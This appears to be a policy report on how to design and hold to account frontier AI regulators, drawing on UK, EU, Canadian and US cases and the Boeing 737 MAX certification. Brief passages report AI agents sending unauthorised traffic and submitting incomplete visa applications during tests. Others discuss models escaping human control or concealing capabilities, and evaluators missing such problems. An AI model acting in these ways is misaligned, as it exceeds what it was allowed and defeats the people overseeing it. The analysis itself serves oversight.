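The argument from expertise is that the decisions need specialists, and that specialists will not join, stay or speak frankly in a body whose findings ministers can change. The first premise is plainly right, but the second is doubtful, because the AI Security Institute recruited enough specialists to test more than 30 models while it was a unit inside government.

The Institute does not control what the public hears. 10 Downing Street explained that the Institute published its November 2026 letter on the growing risks of AI because the Prime Minister asked it to. He deserves some credit for that, but a prime minister who found the letter embarrassing could have withheld it. An independent body could have published it anyway. Frank publication is therefore a better reason for independence than recruitment.

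Critics reply that experts bring loyalties with them. George Stigler, an American economist, argued in 1971 that industries often come to control the agencies that regulate them, because companies care intensely about the rules and the public hardly notices them. Frontier AI seems prone to this. Most people who understand the models have worked for one of a few developers or might like to, so a regulator independent of ministers could end up close to the companies. A minister can counter this by appointing someone from outside the field or by questioning a regulator that never refuses anything.

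Companies lobby ministers too, so putting the regulator under a minister would do little by itself to protect it from industry influence. It would help more to ban senior testers from working for developers for a year or two after they leave, and to give the regulator a legal right of access to models. While access is voluntary, testers have to stay on good terms with the companies whose models they test.

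### Even-handedness and the promotion of AI

Besides regulating AI companies, governments buy their software, court their investment and ask their executives for advice. A ruling that delays one company's model helps its rivals. If a minister makes the ruling, the rivals and the public have to trust that nobody traded it for something else. Downing Street says that in late November 2026 Andy Burnham talked about AI risks with the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and was due to speak to OpenAI's chief executive in the following days. There is nothing wrong with such calls, but people would have more reason to question them if he also decided whose model could be released.

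The last argument applies where the government promotes the industry, because a minister whose success depends on new data centres and start-ups has a reason to interpret doubtful test results generously. This danger exists in Britain, where Kanishka Narayan was Minister for AI Opportunities until July 2026. The Joint Committee on Human Rights notes that he now attends Cabinet as Minister for Artificial Intelligence. The new Cabinet committee on AI is also meant both to unlock the technology's opportunities and to manage it safely.

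Nuclear power offers evidence about what happens when one organisation both promotes and regulates an industry. The US Atomic Energy Commission did both until 1974, when Congress abolished it and gave safety to a separate regulator after years of complaints that the commission put promotion ahead of safety. Japan kept its nuclear safety agency inside the ministry that promoted nuclear power until after the Fukushima accident of 2011. A parliamentary inquiry into the accident concluded that the regulators had been too close to the industry to make it safe.

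Separating the two roles moves the conflict between them up to the Cabinet, because someone still has to decide how much growth to give up for safety. This is an improvement, since the Cabinet receives the case for safety in the words of people who are not responsible for growth, and Parliament can compare that case with what ministers decided.

### Security decisions that ministers will not give up

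No government is likely to let an independent body make the final decision on a model that an enemy could use to attack its hospitals. Ministers receive the intelligence and deal with allies, and they would be expected to explain a catastrophe whatever the statute said. A bill that ignored this would encourage them to intervene informally.

The Bank of England's statute offers a better approach. In extreme economic circumstances, the Treasury can take over interest-rate decisions for a limited time by an order that it must put before Parliament. No government has used this power. It lets ministers act in a crisis, but using it would be so conspicuous that they would need a very good reason.

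Such a power would be harder to confine in AI. Few decisions about interest rates concern national security, but the main tests of a frontier model check whether it can help with cyberattacks or biological weapons, so ministers could describe almost any case as a security case. The act should therefore limit the power by circumstance rather than subject matter. It might let a minister use the power only when the decision depends on secret information that the regulator cannot see, or when a threat requires action before the regulator could complete its procedure.

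### British proposals and the government's silence

The Joint Committee on Human Rights, which is made up of MPs and peers, published the most ambitious British design for an AI regulator on 14 September 2026. Its report makes 20 formal recommendations, including an AI Bill and a new regulator (Rijo, 2026, *UK government faces 2-month deadline to answer MPs and peers*). According to Computer Weekly, at least 13 British regulators have some responsibility for AI, but none is dedicated to it. In its press release, *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks*, the committee calls for "a single, independent AI oversight body" with a statutory basis.

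A legal briefing on Mondaq lists the powers the committee wants the body to have. The body would test AI systems, approve high-risk uses in advance, and keep a system off the market or order its withdrawal. It would also write mandatory codes, punish companies that broke them, and order remedies for individuals. The AI Security Institute would get its own statutory basis, and developers would have to submit new powerful models to it.

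These powers would give the body a large role in making rules as well as in individual decisions. The committee prefers to put broad principles in the act and the detail in codes, which can be changed faster. If ministers could send draft codes back, as they can with Ofcom's, the new regulator would be much less independent than its title suggests. A bill would also have to specify who appoints the regulator's head and who funds it.

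The committee wants to prohibit very powerful systems that risk causing widespread and very serious harm, including those able to escape effective human control. This would strain any such arrangement, because a regulator applying the ban could end a company's main line of business with one finding, and ministers are unlikely to stay out of that decision. Parliament could help by defining the prohibited ability as precisely as it can in the act, leaving the regulator to establish whether a particular model has it.

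Ludlam, Beard and O'Connor (2026), in *AI & Human Rights*, object that a single body might lack the specialist knowledge to oversee AI in fields as different as healthcare and legal services. Computer Weekly reported that regulators told the committee they would rather have a body to coordinate them. Lack of specialist knowledge is a good objection to one regulator for all uses of AI, but a weaker objection to a small regulator for frontier models, because the same model serves hospitals and law firms, and neither field's regulator can test it.

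The government had two months to reply. In Open Rights Group's *Joint letter for rights-based AI Regulation* (2026), campaigners and experts complained to the Prime Minister that no response had appeared, although the deadline was 14 November. The version on the group's website is dated 1 December. Privacy International's *PI seeks to inform inquiry of UK Joint Committee on Human Rights* also records that the deadline passed without any commitments. A late reply is not a refusal, but members can properly ask Narayan which of the recommendations are holding it up, since he gave evidence to the inquiry and kept the portfolio through the change of prime minister.

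MLex's *UK urged to create independent AI watchdog by privacy campaign group* (2026) reports that Open Rights Group proposed a watchdog independent of both government and industry, with adequate funding, accountability to Parliament and the power to block uses of AI. Britain already has a similar body, the Electoral Commission. A committee chaired by the Speaker examines its budget, and the Commons approves its commissioners. These arrangements protect its money and appointments from ministers better than Ofcom's do, so it is a useful model for an AI regulator's finances. It would be a worse model for deciding how much risk is acceptable, because no minister would have to defend the decision.

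The Tony Blair Institute, a think tank founded by the former prime minister, has argued for an AI institute that is independent of ministers but does not regulate. There are good reasons to separate testing from regulation. Developers may share more with testers who cannot fine them, and testers who do not decide cases have less reason to bias their findings towards a convenient answer. Making the institute independent would reduce democratic control very little, because it would only report what it found. But developers could ignore its results, so it would need either a regulator to act on them or a minister who must tell Parliament why nobody has acted on them.

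### Canada and the European Union

Canada's proposed Artificial Intelligence and Data Act would have left nearly all regulatory power with a minister. The government introduced it in June 2022 as part of a larger bill, C-27, which lapsed when Parliament was prorogued in January 2025. The minister could have named a senior official of his department as AI and Data Commissioner to help him administer and enforce the act. He could have delegated powers to the Commissioner, but not the power to make regulations. The minister could also have ordered a company to stop using a high-impact system that posed a serious risk of imminent harm.

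Accountability would have been very clear, because the Commissioner had no authority of his own and the House of Commons could have questioned the minister about any order. But the minister in charge was the one for innovation, science and industry, whose job included helping Canadian AI companies grow. A Commissioner who served at the minister's pleasure and had only delegated powers would have found it hard to stop a product that the minister had praised. Critics objected to the minister's dual role, and in 2023 the minister, François-Philippe Champagne, proposed amendments to clarify and strengthen the Commissioner's role, but they lapsed with the rest of the bill.

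The European Union's AI Act combines both approaches. Article 70 requires national authorities, which supervise most uses of AI, to act independently, impartially and without bias. This is weaker than the "complete independence" EU law requires of data protection authorities. The Court of Justice enforced the stronger standard against Germany in 2010, because state governments could supervise the data protection authorities, and against Hungary in 2014, because Hungary had ended its data protection supervisor's term early. Under the AI Act, a country can choose an agency under a ministry, as Denmark did with its Agency for Digital Government, provided that the agency's decisions are impartial.

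The Act relies on the AI Office, inside the Commission, to oversee the most capable models, even though independence might seem to matter most for them. One reason is that the EU treaties forbid commissioners to take instructions from national governments, so the Commission counts as independent in a way that a national cabinet does not. Another is that the Court of Justice has long restricted how much discretion EU institutions may hand to separate agencies, and deciding whether a model's risks are acceptable takes a lot of discretion.

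But the Commission is a political body with other aims. It promotes European AI, partly through the AI Office itself, and negotiates trade with the United States, where most of the companies it can fine are based. According to press reports, it delayed a competition fine on Google for a few days in September 2025 after its trade commissioner objected. It then fined the company €2.95 billion. The case shows that a commissioner with other responsibilities can intervene in an individual decision, but the delay was short and the fine was large, so it does not show that trade concerns decided the outcome.

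Members of the European Parliament can at least question the commissioner about a decision on a model, because the Commission makes the decision. But they can dismiss the commissioners only as a group, and only with two-thirds of the votes cast, so censure is too drastic a response to one bad decision.

| Body | Appointment of its head | Budget | Detailed rules | Individual decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
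| UK AI Security Institute | Ministers and officials | Ministers | None that bind developers | None that bind developers |
| Ofcom | Minister appoints the chair | Mostly company fees, up to a limit the government agrees | Ofcom, but the minister can send codes back | Ofcom |
| Canada's proposed Commissioner | Minister | Minister's department | Cabinet and minister | Minister, or the Commissioner by delegation |
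| EU AI Office | Commission | Commission, within the EU budget | Commission | Commission |

In a parliamentary system, a frontier AI regulator should probably be set up more like Ofcom than like the others. It should make individual decisions independently of ministers, because that is where they have the most to gain from favouritism and the least to add. The only exception should be a highly visible emergency power. Ministers should set the acceptable level of risk and be able to reject a code, provided they do so publicly and give reasons. They can reasonably choose the regulator's head if a committee questions the candidate first and dismissal requires cause. A budget fixed for several years would protect the regulator from quiet retaliation through funding cuts, but it would need an exception in case its work suddenly grows.

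### Presidential control in the United States

The arrangement depends on a rule that the head of a regulator can be dismissed only for reasons such as neglect of duty. The United States no longer allows this rule for most regulators. Congress protected the heads of many agencies in this way for ninety years, but on 29 June 2026 the Supreme Court held 6–3 in Trump v. Slaughter that the protection was unconstitutional for the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection and competition law.

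President Trump dismissed Rebecca Slaughter, a commissioner of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC). The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) sets out the Supreme Court majority's reasoning in her case. The majority reasoned that the Constitution gives the executive power to one president, and that an agency exercises that power when it makes rules for private parties, judges cases against them or sues them for the government. The president must therefore be able to remove the agency's leaders at will. The Court overruled Humphrey's Executor, the 1935 decision that had upheld FTC commissioners' protection against dismissal without cause.

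Chief Justice Roberts made the democratic argument against independence, that officials whom the president can remove stay "accountable to the President, and the President to the people" (quoted in Democracy Docket's *Shattering decades of precedent, Supreme Court expands Trump's dismissal powers*). But voters judge a president on everything at once, and a president in a second term cannot stand again. A British minister who controlled a regulator would at least have to take questions about it in Parliament the following week, whereas presidents almost never appear before Congress.

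The decision formally covers only the FTC, but similar protections at dozens of commissions now look precarious. Michigan Public's *Supreme Court cements Trump's power over agencies long considered independent* (2026) reports that Trump has also dismissed the Democratic members of agencies that deal with workplace discrimination and unsafe products. On the same day, the Court kept the protection for governors of the Federal Reserve, the American central bank, citing its "distinct historical tradition". Bomboy (2026), in *Supreme Court allows Trump to fire FTC member but not Fed director*, describes that ruling as narrow because it rested on the government's failure to let the governor argue her case. An AI commission would have no such tradition. If it could fine developers or hold back their models, the president could almost certainly dismiss its members at will.

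Roberts left room for agencies that assist Congress with its own functions. Congress could probably set up an institute to test models and report to Congress, whose leaders the president could not dismiss, as long as the institute issued no orders to companies. This is close to the Tony Blair Institute's proposal, which looked weak in Britain but may be the most independent design available in America.

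Even before the ruling gave the president a firm power over appointments, Trump had gained a say over the independent agencies' rule-making. An executive order of 18 February 2025, *Ensuring Accountability for All Agencies*, requires them to send significant draft rules to the White House budget office for review and to consult the White House on their priorities. It also bars officials from advancing, as the government's position, any reading of the law that contradicts the president's or the Attorney General's. The order exempts the Federal Reserve's decisions on interest rates but not its supervision of banks.

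Congress can still ask an agency and the budget director what the agency sent to the White House and what the White House changed. It can also ask commissioners whether anyone in the White House wanted them to open or drop a case. But the president could fire a commissioner the same day for answering too frankly, and Congress cannot reinstate a fired commissioner.

Congress has better ways to act beforehand. The Congressional Research Service suggests that it could withdraw an agency's powers, require a minimum number of members before the agency can act, or require a supermajority vote so that the minority party must agree. Each would slow the agency down. A delay may be tolerable when the agency is reviewing a merger, but could be dangerous when a developer is about to release a harmful model. A president can also veto such laws, and overriding a veto takes 290 votes in the House and 67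 in the Senate if every member votes. Democrats won at least 259 House seats and 56 Senate seats in November 2026, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). But the Senate majority can reject a president's nominees without the other party's votes.

### The White House accord

Legislators have even less to hold an agency to on frontier AI, because the main federal arrangement is not based on a statute. On 29 September 2026, Trump and the leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. ("Super intelligence" is the administration's new official term for AI.) Each company promised to monitor its models for dangerous abilities and unintended hacking. An internal team and then an outside auditor would check that the monitoring worked, and an independent board committee would read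 their reports and make sure the problems were fixed.

Trump called the accord "morally binding", but Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) notes that it has no formal enforcement mechanism. Business Standard's *US AI accord* adds that it creates no common government-appointed auditor and no single testing method. Two companies could therefore both keep their promises while their auditors measured different things. The signatories acknowledged that turning the steps into law later might make sense, according to the text in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders*.

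On 4 October the president announced a Super Intelligence Force under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) says the force has 120 days to report, which gives it until 1 February 2027. In MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the 'Cop on the Beat'*, Clayton says it is considering mandatory incident reports. He also says that when officials learned that Anthropic's agents had submitted incomplete visa applications to the State Department during tests, they immediately told the company to help those affected, patch its systems and stop it happening again. That instruction was probably sensible, but the president's own staff gave it to a single company, with no procedure to record it.

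Control of individual cases is tightening elsewhere too. The National Law Review's *The Implications of DOJ's New Super Intelligence Task Force* describes a Justice Department memorandum of 13 October. Under the memorandum, prosecutors should notify a central task force, if it asks, when they seek to open an AI investigation and before they seek charges or settle. There are ordinary reasons for this, such as preventing two offices from pursuing the same company, but it would also let political appointees learn of a case against a favoured developer early enough to discourage it.

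The worry about favouritism is plausible. Lau and colleagues report that Trump lobbied Nvidia's board directly before it reinstated its chief executive in November, 11 days after he had resigned. Nvidia is one of the accord's signatories, and Trump, as president, can dismiss the officials who might investigate the company.

The accord could still gain some legal force indirectly. The FTC has long used the American law against deceiving consumers to pursue companies that broke public promises about privacy, and it might treat a broken promise under the accord the same way. Its chairman, Andrew Ferguson, has already opened an investigation of several AI companies. But he is also a vice chair of the president's Force and, since Slaughter, keeps his post only while the president wants him there.

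Congress can ask the companies whether they have done what they promised. They are to have internal teams and outside auditors by the end of 2026, and their board committees are to meet by 31 January 2027, according to a timetable in *Kdo ohlídá umělou inteligenci?*, a Czech news report published by iDNES.cz in December 2026. Democrats will control subpoenas from 3 January 2027 (Hendrix and Jackson 2026, *Anticipating the Next Congress's Tech Investigations Agenda*), so a committee could demand the audit reports. It could also ask Clayton which incidents his Force knew about and what it told the companies to do, though he may insist on answering some of those questions in private.

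No official has a duty to enforce the accord, so Congress cannot ask one why he failed to. Nor can it ask a court to make a company comply with the accord itself. If an auditor finds a serious fault and the board does nothing, members can embarrass the company at a hearing and ask the president's appointees whether they still consider self-policing adequate. To do more, Congress would have to write the duties into law and name someone to enforce them, and the president could dismiss that person.

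## Judging technical work that ministers and legislators cannot do themselves

If an independent regulator missed a dangerous ability in a model, most ministers and members of parliament could not tell from its report. They have to judge the work of regulators who know more than they do, and those regulators depend on developers who know even more.

### The principal-agent problem

Economists call someone who delegates a task the principal and whoever carries it out the agent. Delegation becomes a problem when the agent knows more than the principal and wants something different. A legislature is the principal of the agency it creates, and the agency acts as a similar kind of principal to the companies whose tests it relies on. Caputo (2025), in *(When) Should We Delegate AI Governance to AIs?*, points out that Congress often creates an agency because it does not understand a field, so the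 gap in knowledge exists from the start. Industry influence or internal pressures can then cause the agency's aims to drift from its public purpose.

Suppose an agency clears a model and later realises that its testers made a mistake. If it hides the error, it gains g, mainly by avoiding bad headlines and an unpleasant hearing. Someone discovers the error anyway with probability q, and the agency then loses F, in reputation, budget and perhaps its leaders' jobs. Hiding the error therefore gains the agency g − qF on average, so it does better to disclose when qF exceeds g. With g = 1 and F = 5, disclosure is better when q exceeds 20%.

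A legislature can influence all three quantities. Auditors and whistleblower protections raise q. Harsher consequences for concealment raise F, but they may also lead officials to hide evidence more carefully, which lowers q. Legislators can lower g by treating an agency more leniently when it reports its own mistakes. If they attack it harshly, g might rise to 3, and the agency would gain by hiding any error with less than a 60% chance of discovery.

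The agency's head cares about the chance that an error will be discovered while he is still in the job. If there is a 30% chance that the error will come out, but half of that chance falls after he has left, he faces only a 15% chance of discovery while in office and has a reason to keep quiet.

Developers face the same calculation with larger sums. A company that conceals a bad test result might save a launch worth hundreds of millions of dollars. If the penalty is smaller than that gain, concealment is profitable even when discovery is certain. Members examining the Australian bill should therefore compare its "significant penalties" with what a delayed launch would cost a developer.

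The model assumes that the agent knows about the error. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) recounts a case where this was only partly true. OpenAI's engineers noticed some unauthorised traffic from the company's agents in May 2026, but did not understand its wider significance until an audit in July. Penalties cannot make people disclose a danger they have not recognised, so somebody else has to look for it.

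### What a second opinion adds

If two evaluators each miss 20% of 1,000 dangerous models, and their errors are independent, the second misses 20% of the 200 models that the first missed. Neither evaluator catches those 40 models, which are 4% of the total.

The two evaluators are unlikely to make independent errors. They may use the same published tests, or the developer may have refused to give either of them a version of the model without its safeguards. Suppose each evaluator misses 200 of 1,000 models, and half of those misses come from such a shared blind spot. Both then miss the same 100 models. Each also misses 100 of the other 900, and if those misses are independent, about 11 models are missed by both. Together they miss 111 models, or about 11%, nearly three times as many as if all their errors were independent.

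A third evaluator with the same blind spot would hardly help, because all three would still miss about 101 models. Giving one of the original two full access would help far more. If that evaluator then missed only one in nine of the models in the blind spot, as it does elsewhere, the pair would miss about 22 models, or 2%. A minister who announces a second opinion should therefore be able to explain what the second evaluator could see that the first could not.

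The assumption that half the misses overlap is only for illustration. A regulator could estimate the real overlap by giving its evaluators models in which engineers had hidden a dangerous ability and counting how often the evaluators missed it in the same models. A committee could ask for that figure and understand it without knowing how the tests work.

Second opinions also produce more false alarms. If two evaluators each wrongly object to 5% of safe models, their errors are independent, and one objection is enough to hold a model back, they will together delay almost 10% of safe models. Someone has to decide beforehand what happens when the evaluators disagree, and that is partly a value choice, like setting a pass mark.

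### The shortage of staff and expertise

Evaluators are scarce, and some regulators have far more than others. Andrew Breeze told the Joint Committee on Human Rights in February 2026 that Ofcom had around 100 technology experts and around 60 experts in AI and machine learning. He considered the pace of change a bigger challenge than resources. At the same hearing, Mary-Ann Stephenson, chair of the Equality and Human Rights Commission, said the commission's long budget freeze amounted to a 35% cut and that it had taken on more work in the meantime. Computer Weekly reported that much of regulators' enforcement is reactive because they lack capacity. A frontier AI regulator with the same problem might act only after harm has occurred.

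Members can ask, without any technical knowledge, how many of a regulator's staff have tested a frontier model themselves, how long posts stay vacant, and how many testers left for a developer last year. The answers help show whether the regulator can do the work, which headcount alone does not.

A regulator can also make companies pay for some of the expertise. The Information Commissioner's Office is gaining a power to require technical reports, and Britain's financial regulators can already make a firm pay for a report by an outside specialist. But a specialist who hopes for more work from the firm has a reason to soften the report, so the regulator should choose the specialist.

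Regulators may also use AI to check AI. Caputo suggests that an AI system could research where to set a threshold for fuller testing, while an accountable person might still have to accept or reject its proposal. This could save much staff time, but it adds another agent whose work the principal cannot easily check. If the regulator uses a developer's own model to assess that developer's next one, the two models may well overlook the same problems.

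The cheapest way for a regulator to cope with a shortage of experts is to let the company's own staff do the checking, but this can go wrong, as it has in American aviation.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed, one off Indonesia in October 2018 and the other in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing all 346 people on board. In both cases a faulty sensor triggered software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which repeatedly pushed the nose down until the pilots lost control. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had certified the aircraft in March 2017.

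The fullest account of the certification is the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), which the committee's Democratic staff wrote after an 18-month investigation. American law allows the FAA to delegate certification work to qualified people, including a manufacturer's employees. About 1,500 Boeing employees acted as the FAA's "authorized representatives" while Boeing paid and supervised them. The FAA office that oversaw them had about 45 staff, including 24 engineers.

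The scheme was supposed to cover familiar, low-risk designs, leaving the FAA to review anything new or critical to safety. In 2013 the FAA delegated 28 of 87 certification tasks on the MAX to Boeing. By November 2016, four months before it certified the aircraft, it had delegated 79 of 91. These included safety documents about MCAS that the FAA had originally kept for itself.

In a 2012 simulator test, a Boeing pilot took more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated wrongly, a result he found "catastrophic". Federal guidance assumed that pilots would respond within four seconds. Boeing recorded the result in at least six internal documents, and at least four of the authorized representatives knew of it. The committee found no evidence that anyone told the FAA, and no rule required them to.

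In March 2016 Boeing redesigned MCAS so that it could move the aircraft's tail surface further at low speed. Hours later the company asked the FAA for permission to remove MCAS from the pilots' manual. The officials who agreed did not learn of the redesign until after the first crash. The committee could not establish whether Boeing had coordinated the two steps.

Boeing had a strong financial reason to keep MCAS inconspicuous. It had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of at least $1 million on each aircraft if the FAA required simulator training for pilots moving from the previous model. Southwest had ordered 200, so Boeing stood to lose at least $200 million. It had settled a series of earlier FAA cases for $12 million, with up to $24 million more to pay if it broke the agreement. Even if Boeing had been certain to be caught, a penalty of that size would have been less than the discounts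 it stood to avoid. A crash would cost Boeing far more than $200 million, but managers who thought a crash very unlikely would have given that cost little weight.

In a November 2016 Boeing survey, 97% of the representatives said they knew how to report undue pressure, and 90% felt comfortable raising it with their managers. Yet 39% had experienced it, and 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it. A legislator who asked only whether Boeing had a reporting procedure would have been reassured without learning about these problems.

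More information would not have solved everything, because FAA managers sometimes overruled their own specialists, including on rudder cable protection for the MAX and lightning protection for the Boeing 787.

Many people explained their actions afterwards, but few accepted fault. Dan Elwell, the FAA's acting head, acknowledged to the committee in May 2019 that MCAS should have been classed as critical to safety. But the FAA's own draft review found that Boeing had broken no regulations. The Department of Transportation, which oversees the FAA, handed over about 42,000 pages of records, compared with nearly 550,000 from Boeing. It also repeatedly refused to say how its search for records was going.

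At Boeing, the chief project engineer, Michael Teal, had approved the redesign without knowing that MCAS depended on a single sensor. He said he had relied on the programme's engineers, none of whom he formally supervised. Keith Leverkuhn, who had run the programme, told the committee's staff that he still considered the aircraft's development a success. When asked about discipline, the company said the time for accountability would come once the MAX was safely back in service.

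Boeing's board removed the chief executive, Dennis Muilenburg, in December 2019. In January 2021 the company agreed to pay more than $2.5 billion to settle a criminal charge of conspiring to defraud the FAA. Prosecutors charged only one person, a former Boeing pilot, and a jury acquitted him in 2022.

Since one party's staff wrote the report, its harsher judgements call for some caution. A review committee appointed by the Secretary of Transportation judged the certification system more favourably. But an international panel of aviation regulators also concluded that the FAA had delegated too much and had too little insight into MCAS. Aviation authorities around the world rely on delegation, and the American fatality rate had fallen by 95% in twenty years, so delegating was not reckless in itself. The FAA's mistake was to delegate the new and dangerous parts of the work, and then to know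 too little to take them back.

### How far the case carries over to AI

Frontier AI is in one respect in a worse position than aviation was, because most AI regulators have no legal power to certify the technology themselves, and developers already do most of the testing. The FAA began with that power and delegated much of it. Like Boeing's representatives, an AI company's safety staff may know about a bad result while being paid by an employer that wants to launch.

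AI also has fewer settled standards than aviation. Anyone at the FAA who saw the simulator result could have compared the pilot's ten-second response with the four seconds assumed in FAA guidance. An AI developer might disclose every test it ran and still leave the regulator unsure which results were alarming. Harm from AI is also harder to trace. The FAA grounded the MAX three days after the second crash, partly because the two flights looked so similar. If a gang uses an AI model to help write malicious software, investigators may never learn which model it used. That lowers q, the chance that concealment is discovered, so the penalty for concealment needs to be higher.

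Outsiders can test an AI model much more easily than an aircraft. An evaluator with proper access can run the same model thousands of times without asking the developer how it behaves, whereas the FAA could not realistically have built its own 737 to test. AI regulators should therefore insist on doing some of the important tests themselves, even if they leave the rest to developers.

The duty to disclose is the aviation safety rule that applies best to AI. Boeing could lawfully withhold its most important test result because no rule required the company to disclose it. Congress responded in December 2020 by legally requiring aircraft manufacturers to disclose safety-critical information. An AI act should likewise require developers to give the regulator any test result that suggests serious danger, even if the regulator did not request the test.

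### Reviewers, advisers and embedded evaluators

The simplest remedy is for the regulator to publish its reasons. Nobody can argue with the single word "cleared", but if the regulator also publishes an estimated chance of misuse of between 1% and 4%, and says that the developer withheld the version without safeguards, outside experts can object and legislators can take up their objections. The regulator must give the reasons it actually acted on rather than a justification it thought of later, as Caputo notes American courts require of agencies. Some details of a test would help attackers, so the regulator should give the full report to reviewers with security clearance and publish the rest.

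Independent reviewers can examine a sample of decisions, which avoids delaying every release. The model gives a rough sample size. With g = 1 and F = 5, a reviewer who always finds the error has to examine more than one decision in five, and a reviewer who finds only half the errors has to examine more than two in five. The regulator must not know in advance which decisions the reviewers will choose. It should not choose the reviewers either, because they would soon learn to write the sort of report that gets them chosen again.

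A minister also needs help inside the department. British departments have chief scientific advisers, and one who understands AI could read a test report and point out what the regulator had left unexplained. The adviser should not decide the case again, because the minister would then be supervising the regulator indirectly. If the advice is private, Parliament also cannot tell whether the minister followed it. During the Covid-19 pandemic, the British government started to publish the minutes of its scientific advisory group, which let Parliament compare the advice with the decisions.

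Under the European Union's AI Act, a scientific panel of expert advisers who are independent of AI companies can send the AI Office a "qualified alert" about a general-purpose model. It can do this when it suspects that the model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level or belongs in the class with the heaviest duties. The alert must set out the facts and reasons. The panel can also ask the Commission to demand information from a developer.

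The Commission may investigate after an alert from the panel but does not have to. Alerts are still useful because the Commission cannot later claim that nobody warned it. Members of the European Parliament can ask how many alerts the panel has sent and what happened after each one, even if they could not have written any themselves. But the panel depends on the Commission for access to a developer's information, so both may miss the same problems.

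Embedded evaluators deal with the blind spot more directly. Rosenbacke and colleagues report that in September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed his company to giving outside evaluators permanent, employee-level access, and Sam Altman made the same commitment for OpenAI. Australia's parliamentary committee wants similar access. According to Piper Alderman, the committee also recommended early access for Australian agencies when companies train frontier models in the country.

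The important difference between an embedded evaluator and one of Boeing's authorized representatives is who pays them. Rosenbacke and colleagues argue that outside evaluators must be neither paid by the company nor answerable to it, even when they work in its building. They also point out that today's evaluators can inspect and warn but cannot stop anything.

Evaluators need to be able to report directly to a regulator that can delay a release. An international panel found that Boeing's internal procedures prevented representatives from raising concerns freely with the FAA. Evaluators who share an office with developers for years may also come to share their assumptions, so the regulator should rotate them. These arrangements are not secure while developers give evaluators access voluntarily.

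### What a non-expert can check

Judges often review technical decisions that they could not make themselves. In "hard look" review, an American court asks whether the agency considered the relevant evidence and gave reasons that connect it to the decision. In 1983 the Supreme Court set aside an agency's decision to drop a rule requiring cars to have airbags or automatic seat belts. The agency had found that drivers would detach the belts, but it had not considered requiring airbags instead, an omission the judges could notice without knowing how an airbag works.

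Ministers and legislators can do the same. They can check whether the regulator followed its own procedure, whether it treated similar models alike, and whether it answered the warnings it received. The 737 MAX shows how much such questions might have brought out before the first crash:

| What a non-expert could have asked | What a full answer would have revealed |
|---|---|
| How much of the work does the manufacturer do, and is its share growing? | 28 of 87 tasks in 2013, and 79 of 91 by late 2016 |
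| How many engineers oversee the manufacturer's representatives? | 24 engineers for about 1,500 representatives |
| Has the design changed since the regulator last looked at it? | Boeing had made MCAS more powerful in March 2016 |
| Have managers overruled the technical staff, and why? | They had, over safety features on two aircraft |
| Who has criticised the scheme, and what did the regulator do about it? | The department's inspector general and three unions had |

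Anyone in Congress could have understood the warnings about the FAA's delegation scheme. According to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, the inspector general reported in 2011 that the FAA had not trained its engineers properly for their new role in the scheme. In 2015 he found that the FAA had no adequate way to work out how many overseers it needed, and that the overseers' findings often concerned paperwork. In February 2017, a month before the FAA certified the MAX, the unions warned that a company under financial pressure would not always judge its own designs correctly.

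For AI, Rosenbacke and colleagues want every important decision to have a named owner and a written record of who challenged it beforehand. They suggest counting how many decisions changed after a challenge. This count is a better measure than the number of models the regulator stopped, which could be low because developers had become careful or the regulator had become timid. But a regulator that knew legislators were watching the count could stage a few easy challenges, so legislators should also read some of the records.

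Ministers and legislators can sometimes judge technical work by its results alone. Stephenson told the Joint Committee on Human Rights that Britain's tax authority had used AI to look for people who claimed child benefit after leaving the country, and that 63% of the people in those cases had not left for good. Legislators can see from that figure that the system worked badly, without understanding how it worked. Frontier AI regulators will seldom provide such evidence, because the disasters they are meant to prevent should be rare.

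A non-expert cannot judge whether a test measures the right ability, whether a model concealed what it could do, or whether a risk estimated at 2% should have been 4%. Good procedure does not settle these questions either, since the FAA's own review found that the Boeing 737 MAX, which had two fatal crashes, complied with the rules. When qualified people disagree, a committee can ask each side what test result would change its mind, then ask the regulator to run those tests.

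A minister who cannot assess the science can still be at fault for how he used it. He cannot excuse himself by saying that the subject was too technical if he received a warning and asked nobody to reply to it. But the House should be slow to blame him for the experts' mistakes if he made sure that two evaluators with different access had examined the model and that the regulator had answered their doubts in writing.

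## Answering for rules that change faster than legislation

A regulator can test a model well and still be applying a rule written for the models of two years ago. Unless Parliament has given someone else the power to amend an act, only another act can change it. In the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *Governance of artificial intelligence (AI)* (2023), Michelle Donelan, then Britain's technology secretary, told MPs that legislating takes about a year on average and that the next set of models would come out within six months.

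### How far AI moves while a bill passes

The AI Security Institute measures the length of cyber tasks that AI models can complete on their own, based on how long a human expert would take. IT Pro's *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns* gives the newest results. The Institute first found that this length was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 the doubling time had fallen to under five months, and the strongest models since then have improved even faster.

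If the length doubles every d months, it grows in t months by a factor of 2 to the power t/d:

| Time that passes | Doubling every 8 months | Every 5 months | Every 4 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 1.3 times | 1.5 times | 1.7 times |
| 6 months | 1.7 times | 2.3 times | 2.8 times |
| 1 year | 2.8 times | 5.3 times | 8 times |
| 2 years | 8 times | 28 times | 64 times |

Assuming the faster recent pace is a doubling every four months, the length of tasks AI can complete would double three times, or grow eightfold, in the year an average bill takes to become law. Some bills take longer. Ministers introduced the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill on 12 November 2025, and MPs were still debating it in late November 2026.

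These figures cover only cyber tasks, and a model that improves quickly at breaking into computers may improve slowly at biology. Test networks also usually have weaker defences than real ones. Testers have few very long tasks to set, so the estimates are least certain for the strongest models. Nobody knows how long the trend will last.

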